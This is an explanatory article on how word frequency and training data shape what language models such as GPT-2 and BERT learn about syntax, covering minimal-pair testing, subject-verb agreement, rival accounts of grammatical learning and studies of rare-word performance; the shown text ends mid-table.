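# How word frequency and training data shape what language models learn about syntax

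## How grammatical knowledge and word frequency are measured in language models

A language model is a computer program that learns to assign probabilities to text from a large body of writing, called its training text. These models produce mostly grammatical sentences although nobody gives them a grammar. Since the mid-2010s, linguists and computer scientists have studied what the models learn about syntax, the rules by which words combine into sentences. Some words and sentence patterns occur millions of times in the training text and others only a handful of times, so part of this research examines whether a model applies a grammatical rule equally well to all of them or mainly to the common ones. This requires both a test of the model's grammatical knowledge and a count of the words and patterns in its training text.

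### How a model assigns probabilities

Most current language models read from left to right. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how they are trained. The model predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the error for that context. After many repetitions, the model can assign a probability to every possible continuation of any opening. The units it predicts are tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. GPT-3, for instance, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Common words are usually single tokens, while rare words tend to be split into several.

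To get the probability of a whole sentence, one multiplies the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on. Researchers normally add logarithms instead, which comes to the same thing:

log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁)

Here w₁ to w_N are the tokens, and the vertical bar means "given". The results are negative, and a result closer to zero means a more probable sentence.

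Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT at Google. It is a masked language model, trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the words on both sides. *Evaluating Syntactic Abilities of Language Models* (Wei and Garrette, 2021) gives the example "the dog _ across the park", where BERT assigns one probability to "runs" and another to "run".

A masked model cannot directly score a whole sentence, because each of its predictions draws on the later words. The usual substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood, hides each token in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens given all the others. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that this inflates the scores of words missing from the model's vocabulary. Such words are split into pieces, and a hidden piece is easy to predict when its neighbors are visible. They correct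 for this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word. The correction matters for research on frequency because the words that are split are mostly rare.

### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

Probability and grammaticality are different things. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability of a sentence as the product of two hidden causes, the message somebody wanted to express and whether the wording came out according to the rules:

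P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

The sum runs over all messages m and over g, which is 1 for a grammatical wording and 0 for an error. A grammatical sentence can be less probable than an ungrammatical one if its message is unlikely. GPT-2, a left-to-right model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

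Researchers test a model's grammatical knowledge with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one acceptable and one not, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model passes if it "prefers" the acceptable sentence, meaning that it gives that sentence the higher probability. Both sentences convey practically the same message, so the message affects their probabilities about equally and the remaining difference reflects the grammar. Because guessing would pass half the pairs, studies report accuracy over hundreds or thousands of them.

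Some linguists object to minimal pairs because people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. They argue that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues found no clear division when they pooled the sentences of five English datasets and tested GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, no scoring method got above 0.75, although the same models chose correctly in about 80% of pairs. Hu and colleagues argue that this is expected because unpaired sentences differ in message as well as grammar. This seems a sound defense of minimal pairs, but they test sensitivity to particular contrasts, which is less than a general ability to recognize ungrammatical sentences. Asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical is also problematic,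 because the answer depends partly on whether the model has learned what "grammatical" means.

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), is the standard collection of minimal pairs for English. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering 12 areas of grammar, including agreement and the use of words like "ever". For example, "The truck has clearly tipped over" is acceptable, but "The truck has ever tipped over" is not. A program generated the pairs by filling linguists' templates with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Individual human judges agreed with the intended answer 88.6% of the time. GPT-2 scored 81.5%, and a simple model built on counts of five-word sequences scored 61.2%. Newer models have not done much better, at least when researchers score them by sentence probability. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) reports an average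 of 79.7% for seven open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters.

Generating test sentences from templates has drawbacks. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP for sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that their program occasionally produces sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but point out that both sentences in a pair are equally odd. This answers the criticism about meaning but not the one about variety.

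The two sentences also need to match in length and word frequency, or the result starts to depend on the scoring rule. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian benchmark of 508 pairs, scored the same left-to-right predictions from one small model in two ways. The model passed 62.0% of the pairs when its log-probabilities were added. It passed 71.1% under SLOR, which subtracts from that sum the log-probability that the tokens' frequencies alone would give, then divides by the number of tokens.

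### Subject-verb agreement as the test case

Much of the research on frequency uses subject-verb agreement, the rule that a verb takes the singular or plural form that matches its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Choosing the right form is easy when the subject and verb are side by side. It is harder when they are separated by an attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject, such as "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". A model that matched each verb to the nearest noun would get this sentence wrong, so success suggests that the model has learned something about sentence structure. Agreement also suits frequency research because researchers can count how often each verb's singular and plural forms occur.

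A model might still succeed by using word associations. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it could arrive at "bark" because it is typically dogs that bark. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, therefore built nonce sentences, which are grammatical but nonsensical. They replaced each content word of a real sentence with a random word of the same grammatical type, so that "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model then has to choose between "finds" and "find". Meaning doesn't help with this choice, but one form may still be much more common than the other.

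The agreement test goes back to *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016). LSTMs are a type of neural network that has since been replaced in most uses by the transformer, the design behind GPT and BERT. On sentences from Wikipedia, an LSTM trained specifically to predict the number of the verb made 0.83% errors, while one trained only to predict the next word made 6.78%. About 95% of the sentences were easy enough to solve from the sequence of nouns alone. On sentences with a single attractor, even a very large Google language model of the time got 28.5% wrong, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to learn the rule. Two years later, Gulordava and colleagues got much better results from carefully tuned LSTMs with no special training in agreement. In English, the networks chose the right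 form in 81.0% of ordinary sentences and 74.1% of nonce ones, though the English test used only 41 original sentences. In Italian, the figures were 92.1% and 85.5%, compared with 94.5% and 88.4% for human volunteers. People lost about as much accuracy on nonce sentences as the networks did, so the drop does not by itself show that the networks lacked an abstract rule. Millière recounts that BERT later came close to perfect on the 2016 sentences, with or without attractors.

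### What "frequency" refers to

Frequency can mean several things. Absolute frequency is how many times a word form occurs in the training text, with "add" and "adds" counted separately. Relative frequency is how often a form occurs compared with the other inflection that could fill the same slot. If a text contained "adds" 1,000 times and "add" 4,000 times, the relative frequency of "adds" would be 1 to 4. Pair frequency is how often two particular words, such as the subject "section" and the verb "adds", occur together in a training sentence. It can be zero even when both words are common. Construction frequency is how often a grammatical pattern occurs, whichever words fill it. For the passive, it is the number of passive sentences in the text, regardless of their verbs.

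Word frequencies are extremely uneven, and they are uneven in a regular way. If one ranks the words of a text from most to least common, the frequency of a word is roughly a constant divided by its rank. The second word occurs about half as often as the first, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often. This is Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who made it well known; Linders and Louwerse (2022), in *Zipf's law revisited*, credit the observation to an earlier writer, Estoup. They give the law in a more general form:

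f = C / r^α

where f is the frequency, r the rank, C a constant and α the Zipf exponent. With α at 1 this is the simple version. A higher exponent makes frequency fall more steeply, so that a few words take up more of the text. In any collection of ordinary writing, then, most of the vocabulary is rare.

The Zipf scale is a logarithmic measure of how common a word is. Each point is a tenfold difference in frequency. A word rated 3 occurs about once per million words, and a word rated 5 about a hundred times. According to White and Arase, the median rating for the nouns, verbs and adjectives in BLiMP is 4.26, or roughly 18 occurrences per million. Zipf ratings usually come from general collections of text, so they only estimate how often a word appeared in a given model's training data.

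### A worked example

Suppose a left-to-right model has to choose between "The strategist analyzes" and "The strategist analyze". Treating each word as one token, the two scores are:

log P(The strategist analyzes) = log P(The) + log P(strategist | The) + log P(analyzes | The strategist)

log P(The strategist analyze) = log P(The) + log P(strategist | The) + log P(analyze | The strategist)

The first two terms are the same in both lines. Subtract the second line from the first and they cancel, which leaves

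log P(analyzes | The strategist) − log P(analyze | The strategist)

The model passes if this difference is positive. Some invented figures, in base-10 logarithms, show what happens when a common noun replaces the rare one:

| Sentence | "The" | Noun | Verb | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strategist analyzes | −1 | −5 | −3 | −9 |
| The strategist analyze | −1 | −5 | −4 | −10 |
| The man analyzes | −1 | −3 | −3 | −7 |
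| The man analyze | −1 | −3 | −4 | −8 |

Both sentences about the strategist are a hundred times less probable than their counterparts about the man, but for each noun the correct sentence is ten times as probable as the incorrect one. A rare word can therefore lower the probability of both sentences in a pair without changing which one is more probable.

A noun's frequency can also indirectly change which verb form the model prefers. The noun's probability cancels when the two sentences are compared, but the model still uses the noun to predict the verb. If "strategist" was so rare in training that the model never learned it is singular, the probabilities of the two verb forms will move closer together or swap order. The frequencies of the verb forms do not cancel. Training text full of "to analyze" and "they analyze" may raise the probability of "analyze" even after a singular noun.

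When whole sentences are compared, the words after the verb also affect the result. Warstadt and colleagues note that "are numerous" is far more probable than "is numerous", so a model could favor "The cats are numerous" over "The cats is numerous" without having predicted the right verb after "The cats". Many agreement studies avoid this by comparing only the probabilities of the two verb forms. With BERT, researchers mask the verb and compare the two candidates for the blank. If they used a pseudo-log-likelihood instead, the terms for the shared words would not all cancel, because a masked model uses the verb to predict the noun, so the noun's term differs between the two sentences.

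### Correlation and controlled retraining

The simplest way to study frequency is to take a finished model, count the words in its training text and check whether the model makes fewer errors on more common words. The weakness of this method is that common words also appear in a wider range of contexts, break into fewer tokens and tend to be common relative to their competing forms. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) found that absolute and relative frequency were so closely correlated that the researchers could not tell from error rates alone which was responsible.

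In controlled retraining, researchers train a new model from scratch on text in which they have deliberately changed one property. To test absolute frequency, for example, they can remove every sentence that contains certain verbs, put back a fixed number, half with singular forms and half with plural, and repeat the training with a different number. If accuracy on those verbs changes from one model to the next while the rest of the text stays nearly the same, the number of examples is very probably the cause. Wei and colleagues did this with BERT. Every condition requires a complete training run, which in practice limits the method to fairly small models, and the results may not carry over to large ones.

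## Three accounts of what language models learn about grammar

Controlled retraining can show that a model makes more agreement errors on a verb because the verb was rare in its training text, but not why rarity matters. The model may have learned a general rule but not which category the rare verb belongs to. It may have no rule and rely on comparisons with stored sentences, too few of which contain the verb. Or it may combine general patterns of varying strength with separate knowledge about individual words. All three accounts have defenders, and much of the debate began in research on how children learn language.

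### Abstract rules with imperfect input

The linguist Noam Chomsky, as Millière recounts, argued that people can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences because they unconsciously apply grammatical rules to structures made of symbols. Such rules refer to categories and not to particular words. Wei and colleagues write the rule for subject-verb agreement as

NUMBER(subject) = NUMBER(verb)

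Anyone who learns that "gorp" is a singular noun can tell that "the gorp adds nothing" is grammatical and "the gorp add nothing" is not, without knowing what a gorp is.

To examine whether BERT works this way, Wei and colleagues defined three hypothetical learners. The idealized symbolic learner represents the categories "singular" and "plural" and applies the rule perfectly. It never misclassifies a word or picks out the wrong subject, so word frequency doesn't affect its accuracy. The item-specific learner has no such categories. It relies entirely on which words have occurred together, so it has no basis for choosing a verb form when the subject and verb never shared a training sentence. Wei and colleagues regard both as theoretical extremes. Their more realistic candidate, the symbolic learner with noisy observations, has the right categories and the right rule but sometimes puts a word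 in the wrong category or misjudges the structure of a sentence. For example, if it has classified "run" as singular, it will follow the rule and produce "the dog run".

The noisy-observations hypothesis is testable because it limits how many agreement errors a model can make. It attributes every such error to a misclassified subject or verb, so a model that misclassifies the subject in 4% of sentences and the verb in 10% should make agreement errors in no more than about 14%. Researchers can estimate the rate of misclassification with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as grammatical number from a model's internal representations. If a model chose the wrong verb form in 40% of sentences while a probe could nearly always identify the correct number for the subject and verb, that would count against the hypothesis. In Wei and colleagues' retraining experiments, BERT's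 errors fitted the hypothesis when verbs were merely rare, but not when the competing form was much more common.

The main appeal of this account is that a learner can infer a lot from a single fact. In principle, the sentence "All of the dogs dax" is enough to establish that "dax" is a plural verb form, and the rule then covers "dax" with every noun. This would explain why a model can choose the right verb in a nonce sentence.

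### Stored examples and analogy

Usage-based linguists believe people build their grammar from the sentences they hear, using general abilities such as categorization. *Exemplar-learning and schematization in a usage-based account of syntactic acquisition* (Abbot-Smith and Tomasello, 2006) points out that young children do not apply a pattern to all the words in a category equally and at the same time, as they should if they had a rule for the whole category. In one experiment the paper describes, children heard made-up verbs in ungrammatical positions, at the beginning or end of the sentence. Four-year-olds changed the sentences to normal English word order 96% of the time, but two-year-olds did so only about half the time. In another, children aged 33 months corrected the word order more often with common verbs like "push" than with less common ones like "shove" or "ram".

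In *Against stored abstractions*, Ambridge (2019) concluded from such evidence that people store no abstractions at all. They store examples, and they produce or understand something new by comparing it on the spot with many of these, giving more weight to the more similar ones. Ambridge argues that abstractions put the boundaries in the wrong places. A category of verbs broad enough to allow both "John feared Bill" and "John frightened Bill" is likely to allow "John laughed Bill" as well, while narrower categories risk excluding sentences that people accept. Ambridge also cites evidence that people are sensitive to the particular examples they have heard. For instance, they do better with sentences that have "he" as the subject and "it" as the object, a very common combination.

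Unlike a lookup table, analogy can extend to word pairs the learner has never encountered. For example, a learner that has never seen "strategist" and "analyzes" together may have stored "the economist analyzes" and "the strategist argues", which are similar enough to favor "the strategist analyzes". Wei and colleagues' item-specific learner cannot make that comparison, so its failure on unseen pairs would not be evidence against analogy.

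The most direct test of analogy in a language model concerns word formation rather than syntax. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) examines English nouns made by adding "-ity" or "-ness" to adjectives. Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity" (availability) and those in "-ish" take "-ness" (selfishness), but those in "-ive" and "-ous" are divided between the two. The researchers chose these nouns because of the divided classes. They argue that rules and analogy make exactly the same predictions on highly regular patterns, including subject-verb agreement.

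They studied GPT-J, an older model with publicly available training text, and compared it with two much simpler programs trained on the adjective-noun pairs in that text. The study's 2024 preprint explains how the programs work. One finds sound patterns that pairs have in common, merges them into increasingly general rules and scores each rule by how reliably it holds. Given a new adjective, it applies the best-scoring rule that fits. The other program forms no rules. It stores all the pairs and adds up the similarities between the new adjective and the stored ones, separately for each ending:

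score(ending) = Σ n(x) · similarity(new adjective, x)

The sum runs over every stored adjective x that takes the ending. One version of the program counts types, meaning that n(x) is always 1 and each word counts once however common it is. The other version counts tokens, so n(x) is the number of times the noun occurs in the training text.

The made-up adjective "pepulative" shows how the accounts differ. The rule program's most reliable matching rule attaches "-ity" to adjectives in "-tive", which gives "pepulativity". Analogy over types gives the same answer because 88 adjectives in "-lative" have nouns in "-ity" and 27 have nouns in "-ness". Analogy over tokens gives "pepulativeness" because "pepulative" is very similar to "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text while "manipulativity" occurs 26 times. GPT-J also chose "pepulativeness".

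Hofmann and colleagues tested 50 made-up adjectives with each of the four suffixes. Both programs matched 89.3% of GPT-J's choices for "-able" and 99.7% for "-ish". For "-ous", analogy over tokens matched 70.3% and the better version of the rule program matched 65.7%. For "-ive", they matched 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The advantage of analogy over the better rule program is therefore modest and comes mainly from "-ous".

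They also looked at real words for which the training text contained only one of the two possible nouns. GPT-J preferred that noun more strongly when it occurred over 100 times than when it occurred ten times or fewer. This was true of all ten suffixes they examined, including "-ish" and "-less", which have practically no exceptions. Rule-based theories usually assume that people generate regular forms each time instead of storing them, so the frequency of a regular noun should not matter. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J does not use a rule for any of the suffixes. The evidence does not establish this, because training a model to predict text encourages it to store common words whether or not it also has a rule that could produce them. The result does count against the traditional view that rules handle the regular forms and memory handles only the exceptions.

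The kind of frequency matters too. When 22 native English speakers judged the same made-up words, analogy over types, which counts each distinct word once, best matched their majority choices, with 76% for "-ive" and 64% for "-ous". GPT-J matched 63.2% and 50.3%, and the larger GPT-4 matched 44% and 40%. People seem to give weight to how many different words follow a pattern, whereas these models give more weight to how often particular words occur. The volunteers were few and highly educated, and both models are several generations old, so the findings may not hold for current models.

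Syntax is harder to explain by analogy. In *Syntax and the failure of analogical generalisation*, a reply to Ambridge, Adger discusses the sentence "Anson kept the picture in the shed". It can mean that Anson stored the picture in the shed or that he held on to the picture that was there. The question "Which shed did Anson keep the picture in?" has only the storage meaning. If a learner formed questions by analogy with pairs like "Jill liked the picture" and "Which picture did Jill like?", both meanings should survive. Adger argues that the second meaning is lost because it requires "in the shed" to be part of the noun phrase "the picture in the shed", and English does not allow a question about something inside such a phrase. A learner would have to represent that structure, which isn't visible in the string of words. Adger also points to phrases like "my neighbour's friend's mother's cat's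 tail". Children do not hear more than two possessors in a row, yet adults know that there is no fixed limit. Another reply, *Abstractions are good for brains and machines*, disputed Ambridge's reading of the evidence from neuroscience and computing.

Ambridge then changed position in *Abstractions made of exemplars* (2020), which calls the choice between examples and abstractions "something of a false dichotomy" and proposes that people store examples but also re-represent them at several levels of abstraction, much as BERT and GPT-3 do. Adger's objections apply to analogies between the surface forms of sentences. They have less force against a neural network that compares internal representations, because those may already encode which words form a phrase. But if they do, the network has learned something abstract, and the disagreement with the rule account is then about whether the categories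 are sharp or graded.

### Graded patterns alongside knowledge of individual words

In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) argue that speakers and models can generalize without rules. They view a language as a network of hundreds of thousands of constructions, which they define as learned associations between a form and a range of functions. Their definition covers single words, fixed idioms and abstract sentence patterns with open slots.

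One of their examples is "X is the new Y". People use it freely to make new sentences, such as "Semiconductor chips are the new oil", but they also remember particular instances, such as "50 is the new 40". A rule would allow anything of the right grammatical category in each slot, but "Orange is the new oil" makes little sense. More abstract patterns also have restrictions. "She told them something" is fine, but "She proclaimed them something" is odd, because verbs that sound Latinate tend not to take two objects.

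Abbot-Smith and Tomasello earlier described how general patterns of this kind could develop. Children keep the examples they hear, and permanent abstract patterns gradually emerge from them. A pattern's strength depends on how many examples support it and how similar those examples are. Abbot-Smith and Tomasello doubt that people make every comparison from scratch, as in Ambridge's original proposal, because repeatedly comparing the same group of sentences probably leaves a lasting trace.

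On this account, hearing an irregular verb form many times makes a child less likely to get it wrong, while hearing a pattern with many different words makes the child more likely to extend it to new ones. German children, for example, tend to overuse the past-tense ending "-t", as in "gespielt" (played), which more verbs take than any other ending. They do not overuse "-en", as in "geschlafen" (slept), although the verbs that take it occur more often in total.

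Weissweiler and colleagues treat constructions that behave almost exactly like rules as a limiting case. English subject-verb agreement is presumably close to that limit, since almost any noun and verb can fill the slots. An obvious strength of this account is that it covers both near-regular and idiosyncratic patterns without a separate mechanism for each.

It also changes how to interpret a model's failures. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a survey of 79 language-technology researchers in which 87% thought language models were not good enough at combining meanings systematically, and 39% thought explicit symbolic rules were necessary. They reply that human judgments of sentences also depend on frequency, plausibility and context, so a model that departs from a strict rule may be behaving as people do. This argument is convincing for "She proclaimed them something" but less so for agreement,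 because "The strategist analyze" is wrong in standard English however rare the noun is.

The account's weakness is that it could describe almost any mixture of general and word-specific behavior as a network of graded constructions. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* is a position paper with no experiments of its own. To test the account, researchers need to measure a pattern's support in the training text independently, for instance by counting how many different verbs occur in the pattern, and then check whether that number predicts how far a model extends it.

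### What each account predicts

Wei and colleagues worked out what noisy observations imply for rare words and unseen pairs. Abbot-Smith and Tomasello contrasted the accounts' predictions about the order in which children learn. The other entries in the table are inferences from the accounts' general claims.

| | Abstract rules with noisy observations | Stored examples and analogy | Graded patterns and knowledge of individual words |
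|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | More errors, but only because the model misclassifies the words | More errors, especially where similar words point to different answers | More errors, but fewer where many different words support the general pattern |
| Unseen word pairs | No loss of accuracy if the model has classified both words correctly | Success if the model has stored similar pairs, less as similarity falls | Success in most cases, with some advantage for familiar pairs |
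| Constructions removed from the training text | Success if rules learned from other sentences also cover the construction | Success to the extent that the remaining sentences resemble it | Partial success with help from related constructions |
| Order of learning | The rule applies to all correctly classified words as soon as the model has learned it | Accuracy grows word by word, with no separate rule appearing later | Learning starts with individual words and becomes more general |

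The analogy and graded-pattern accounts often predict similar results. Both allow a model to learn something about a construction from related sentences after researchers have removed every instance of it from the training data. But on the graded account, the model develops lasting general patterns that can help with a word that has few close neighbors, whereas on Ambridge's original account it can draw only on those neighbors.

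### Why a frequency effect does not decide between them

Suppose a model correctly prefers "The man analyzes" to "The man analyze", but makes the wrong choice when the subject is "strategist". It may have an agreement rule but not have learned that "strategist" is singular. It may have stored so few sentences about strategists that misleading examples outweigh them. Or its general pattern for singular subjects may be too weak to make up for how little it has learned about this noun. All three accounts predict this error and predict that more sentences about strategists would help, so even a perfectly controlled experiment that changed only the frequency of "strategist" could not distinguish between them.

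A frequency effect rules out the idealized symbolic learner, and success on word pairs that never occurred together rules out the lookup table. A model that shows both results must therefore be some other kind of learner. Studies that frame the question as rules against memorization tend to draw stronger conclusions than their results support. They treat good performance on new combinations as evidence of a rule and frequency effects as evidence of memorization, but analogy can produce new combinations without a rule, and a learner with a rule can still make mistakes about rare words.

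A model may choose "combat" over "combats" after a singular subject simply because "combat" is about a hundred times as common in its training text. Wei and colleagues note that such an error could mean either that the model has learned the agreement rule but the more common form overrides it, or that it has no such rule.

The details of a model's errors are more informative than the error count. If a probe can read the correct grammatical number of both subject and verb in the sentences a model gets wrong, misclassification is not the cause. If the errors on rare nouns follow the behavior of similar nouns, that favors analogy. If adding ten new verbs to a pattern helps a model extend it more than repeating one verb ten times, that is what Abbot-Smith and Tomasello's version of the graded account predicts. Hofmann and colleagues' strategy of testing patterns with divided usage can also be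 applied to syntax. English speakers choose between "Jane gave the cake to John" and "Jane gave John the cake" partly according to which verbs they have heard in each pattern, and some verbs allow only one pattern.

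## Whether models handle rare words less grammatically

Language models assign low probabilities to sentences with rare words. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* that human judgments of sentences are much less sensitive to word frequency. Much of this penalty cancels in a minimal pair, but the model may still choose the wrong sentence more often than it would with common words. Estimates of this difference in fully trained models range from no effect to 48 percentage points.

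### Noun frequency and agreement

Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020), in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, examined whether models know the grammar of some nouns better than others. They tested BERT, the largest version of GPT-2, and Transformer-XL, a left-to-right model trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. Six of their ten tasks tested subject-verb agreement, in sentences ranging from "The cat walks" to ones with an attractor in a relative clause. The other four tested whether reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and "themselves" match the noun they refer to, as "himself" matches "defendant" in "The lawyers said the defendant incriminated himself".

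The researchers put each of roughly 700 to 900 nouns into every template and filled the other slots at random, which gave 500 sentences per noun and task. Their score combined the singular and plural versions of each sentence. For "horse" and "walk" it was

score = ½ [log P(The horse walks) − log P(The horse walk) + log P(The horses walk) − log P(The horses walks)]

If a model favors "walk" over "walks" by a fixed amount, whatever the subject, the first difference falls and the second rises by that amount, so the score doesn't change. The score measures how strongly the model's choice of verb depends on the noun.

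Noun frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in these scores. The counts ranged over more than four orders of magnitude, and nouns that occurred about a hundred times did no worse than nouns that occurred a million times. The counts for BERT are approximate because part of its training text was no longer available and Wikipedia was counted in its place.

The nouns did differ, however, and a noun that scored high on one task tended to score high on the others. In Transformer-XL, two underlying dimensions accounted for 73% of the variation across the ten tasks, one related mainly to reflexive pronouns and the other mainly to agreement across relative clauses. Yu and colleagues also compared each pair of models on each task, and in 24 of the 30 comparisons, nouns that scored high with one model tended to score high with the other. They concluded that something about how people use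 these nouns in ordinary writing, other than how often they use them, makes some easier to learn.

They then measured how much evidence a model needs to learn whether a new noun is singular or plural. They added two invented nouns to GPT-2 and BERT, "wug" as a singular and "wuz" as a plural, and trained the models further on just five sentences. Since "wuz" lacks the usual plural ending, the models had to learn its number from the sentences. Five sentences of the form "The wuz are" plus an adjective, or five with a reflexive pronoun, brought both models to roughly the level they reached on real nouns. Sentences with only a present-tense verb after the noun helped less. Sentences that indicated number only through meaning, such as "The wuz nodded in unison", improved the choice of reflexive pronoun but did little for the choice of verb.

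Additional training normally adjusts the whole model, so five sentences with reflexive pronouns could change how it handles reflexives in general. That may be partly why this training helped most on the reflexive tasks. *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (2024) describes a stricter procedure for teaching models the grammatical gender of new nouns, in which only the layers that represent words can change.

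Yu and colleagues regard their results as a paradox. If a model needs little more than a handful of sentences to learn a noun's number, it should learn a noun that occurs a million times almost perfectly, and the differences between common nouns should disappear. Instead, many very common nouns scored poorly. The researchers considered whether models learn a noun's number and later forget it, but rejected this because forgetting should most affect rare nouns, which have longer gaps between occurrences, and rare nouns did no worse. They offer no other explanation. Part of the paradox may come from the score, which measures the size of a model's preference and not how often that preference is correct, so a model can choose the right verb nearly every time for a noun with a modest score.

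The study also provides little evidence about truly rare nouns, because it excluded nouns that were missing from a model's vocabulary or whose singular and plural forms split into different numbers of tokens. In *Structural Supervision Improves Few-Shot Learning and Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained several small models on about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on nouns that occurred between 2 and 100 times in that text. In simple sentences like "The president is", an LSTM chose the right verb more often than chance even for nouns that occurred only twice.

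Further occurrences helped in these simple sentences, mostly with plural nouns, because the models treated an unfamiliar noun as singular until they had evidence to the contrary. Sentences with a phrase or clause between subject and verb were much harder. The LSTM beat chance on them in only one or two of the eight frequency groups, while two models that had also learned from hand-annotated sentence structures did so in four to seven. These models are tiny by current standards, but the two studies suggest that knowledge of a noun's number improves over the first few dozen occurrences and then levels off.

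### Words a model has seen once or never

BabyLM is a competition to train models on about as many words as a child hears, either 10 million or 100 million. Because the training texts are small and public, researchers can count how often each word occurs in them. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) used these counts to test 16 BabyLM models, made up of eight designs, each trained separately on the two texts. It grouped nouns and verbs by how often they occurred, from never to more than 512 times. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, generated the test sentences and filtered out items it could not solve.

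Each item has two correct sentences and two incorrect ones, which the researchers made by swapping the target words. In the test of word meaning, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become sentences about a sleeping boat and a sailing cat. The inflection test swaps forms of one word, as in "He couldn't sleeping last night". The agreement test swaps a singular and a plural noun, so "The strategist analyzes" and "The strategists analyze" become "The strategists analyzes" and "The strategist analyze".

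Using four sentences removes any general preference for one word form, as Yu and colleagues' score does. When Algayres and colleagues scored ordinary pairs instead, agreement accuracy no longer tended to rise with noun frequency.

With all four sentences, accuracy fell from the most common words to the rarest by the following amounts, in percentage points:

| Test | Models trained on 10 million words | Models trained on 100 million words |
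|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Inflection | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Agreement | 12.6 | 7.9 |

The contrast is somewhat larger than it appears from the figures. The meaning test includes only words that occur at least once in the training data, since a model can't be expected to know the meaning of a word it has never seen, while the other two tests also include word forms that never occur. For the models trained on 100 million words, agreement accuracy no longer followed noun frequency reliably across frequency groups, while accuracy on meaning followed it perfectly.

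More text also helped models learn words that appeared the same small number of times in both collections. On average, models learned a word that appeared four times in 100 million words better than one that appeared four times in 10 million. The additional sentences did not contain the word, so they must have helped indirectly, presumably by helping the model better understand the contexts in which the word did appear.

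Algayres and colleagues suspected that models still get agreement right with rare words because they can recognize word endings. If a model splits "strategists" into a stem and "-s", it can identify the plural without knowing the stem. To test this, they trained the same model design with text split into whole words, word pieces from vocabularies of 50,000 and 16,000, or single characters. On the 10-million-word text, average accuracy over the three tests was 72.0% with whole words, 73.6% with the larger word-piece vocabulary, 76.7% with the smaller one, and 81.8% with characters. Larger units were generally better for meaning, but smaller units were clearly better for inflection and agreement, where the character model lost only a little accuracy on rare words.

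*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) supports this explanation. It reports that models mostly scored above 80 to 90% when judging agreement with invented nouns that never appeared in their training data, probably because the plural nouns ended in "-s".

The whole-word model also showed some evidence of forgetting. After training on 100 million words, it was at chance on the meaning of words it had seen once, but it was not at chance after training on 10 million. Algayres and colleagues suggest that a model of fixed size cannot retain everything from a longer text. Models may therefore forget words they see only once, but forgetting cannot explain why Yu and colleagues' common nouns differed.

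### Retrieving similar sentences

Liu and Kim (2026) report a much larger effect on syntax in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*. They sorted minimal pairs from BLiMP and two other collections by the average frequency of all their nouns, verbs and other content words. They called a pair common if the average was over 10,000 occurrences and rare if it was under 1,000. They tested the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and a small GPT-2 that they trained on 50 million words of speech to children, conversations, stories and subtitles.

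Their main aim was to reduce the frequency gap. They drew on a theory in neuroscience which holds that the brain has one system for quickly storing particular experiences and another for slowly learning general patterns. On this view, stored experiences help people with rare words about which they have learned little in general. Liu and Kim imitated the first system by giving each model a searchable memory of training text. For every position in that text, the memory holds the model's internal representation of the preceding words together with the word that came next. During the test, the program finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one, 16 in the main experiment, and combines their next words with the model's own prediction:

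P(word) = 0.25 · P_memory(word) + 0.75 · P_model(word)

| Accuracy (%) | Common words | Rare words | Rare words, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large GPT-2** | | | |
| Subject-verb agreement | 96 | 71 | 83 |
| Questions with "who", "what" etc. | 93 | 69 | 74 |
| Relative clauses | 89 | 41 | 70 |
| **Small GPT-2** | | | |
| Subject-verb agreement | 91 | 60 | 76 |
| Questions with "who", "what" etc. | 92 | 61 | 70 |
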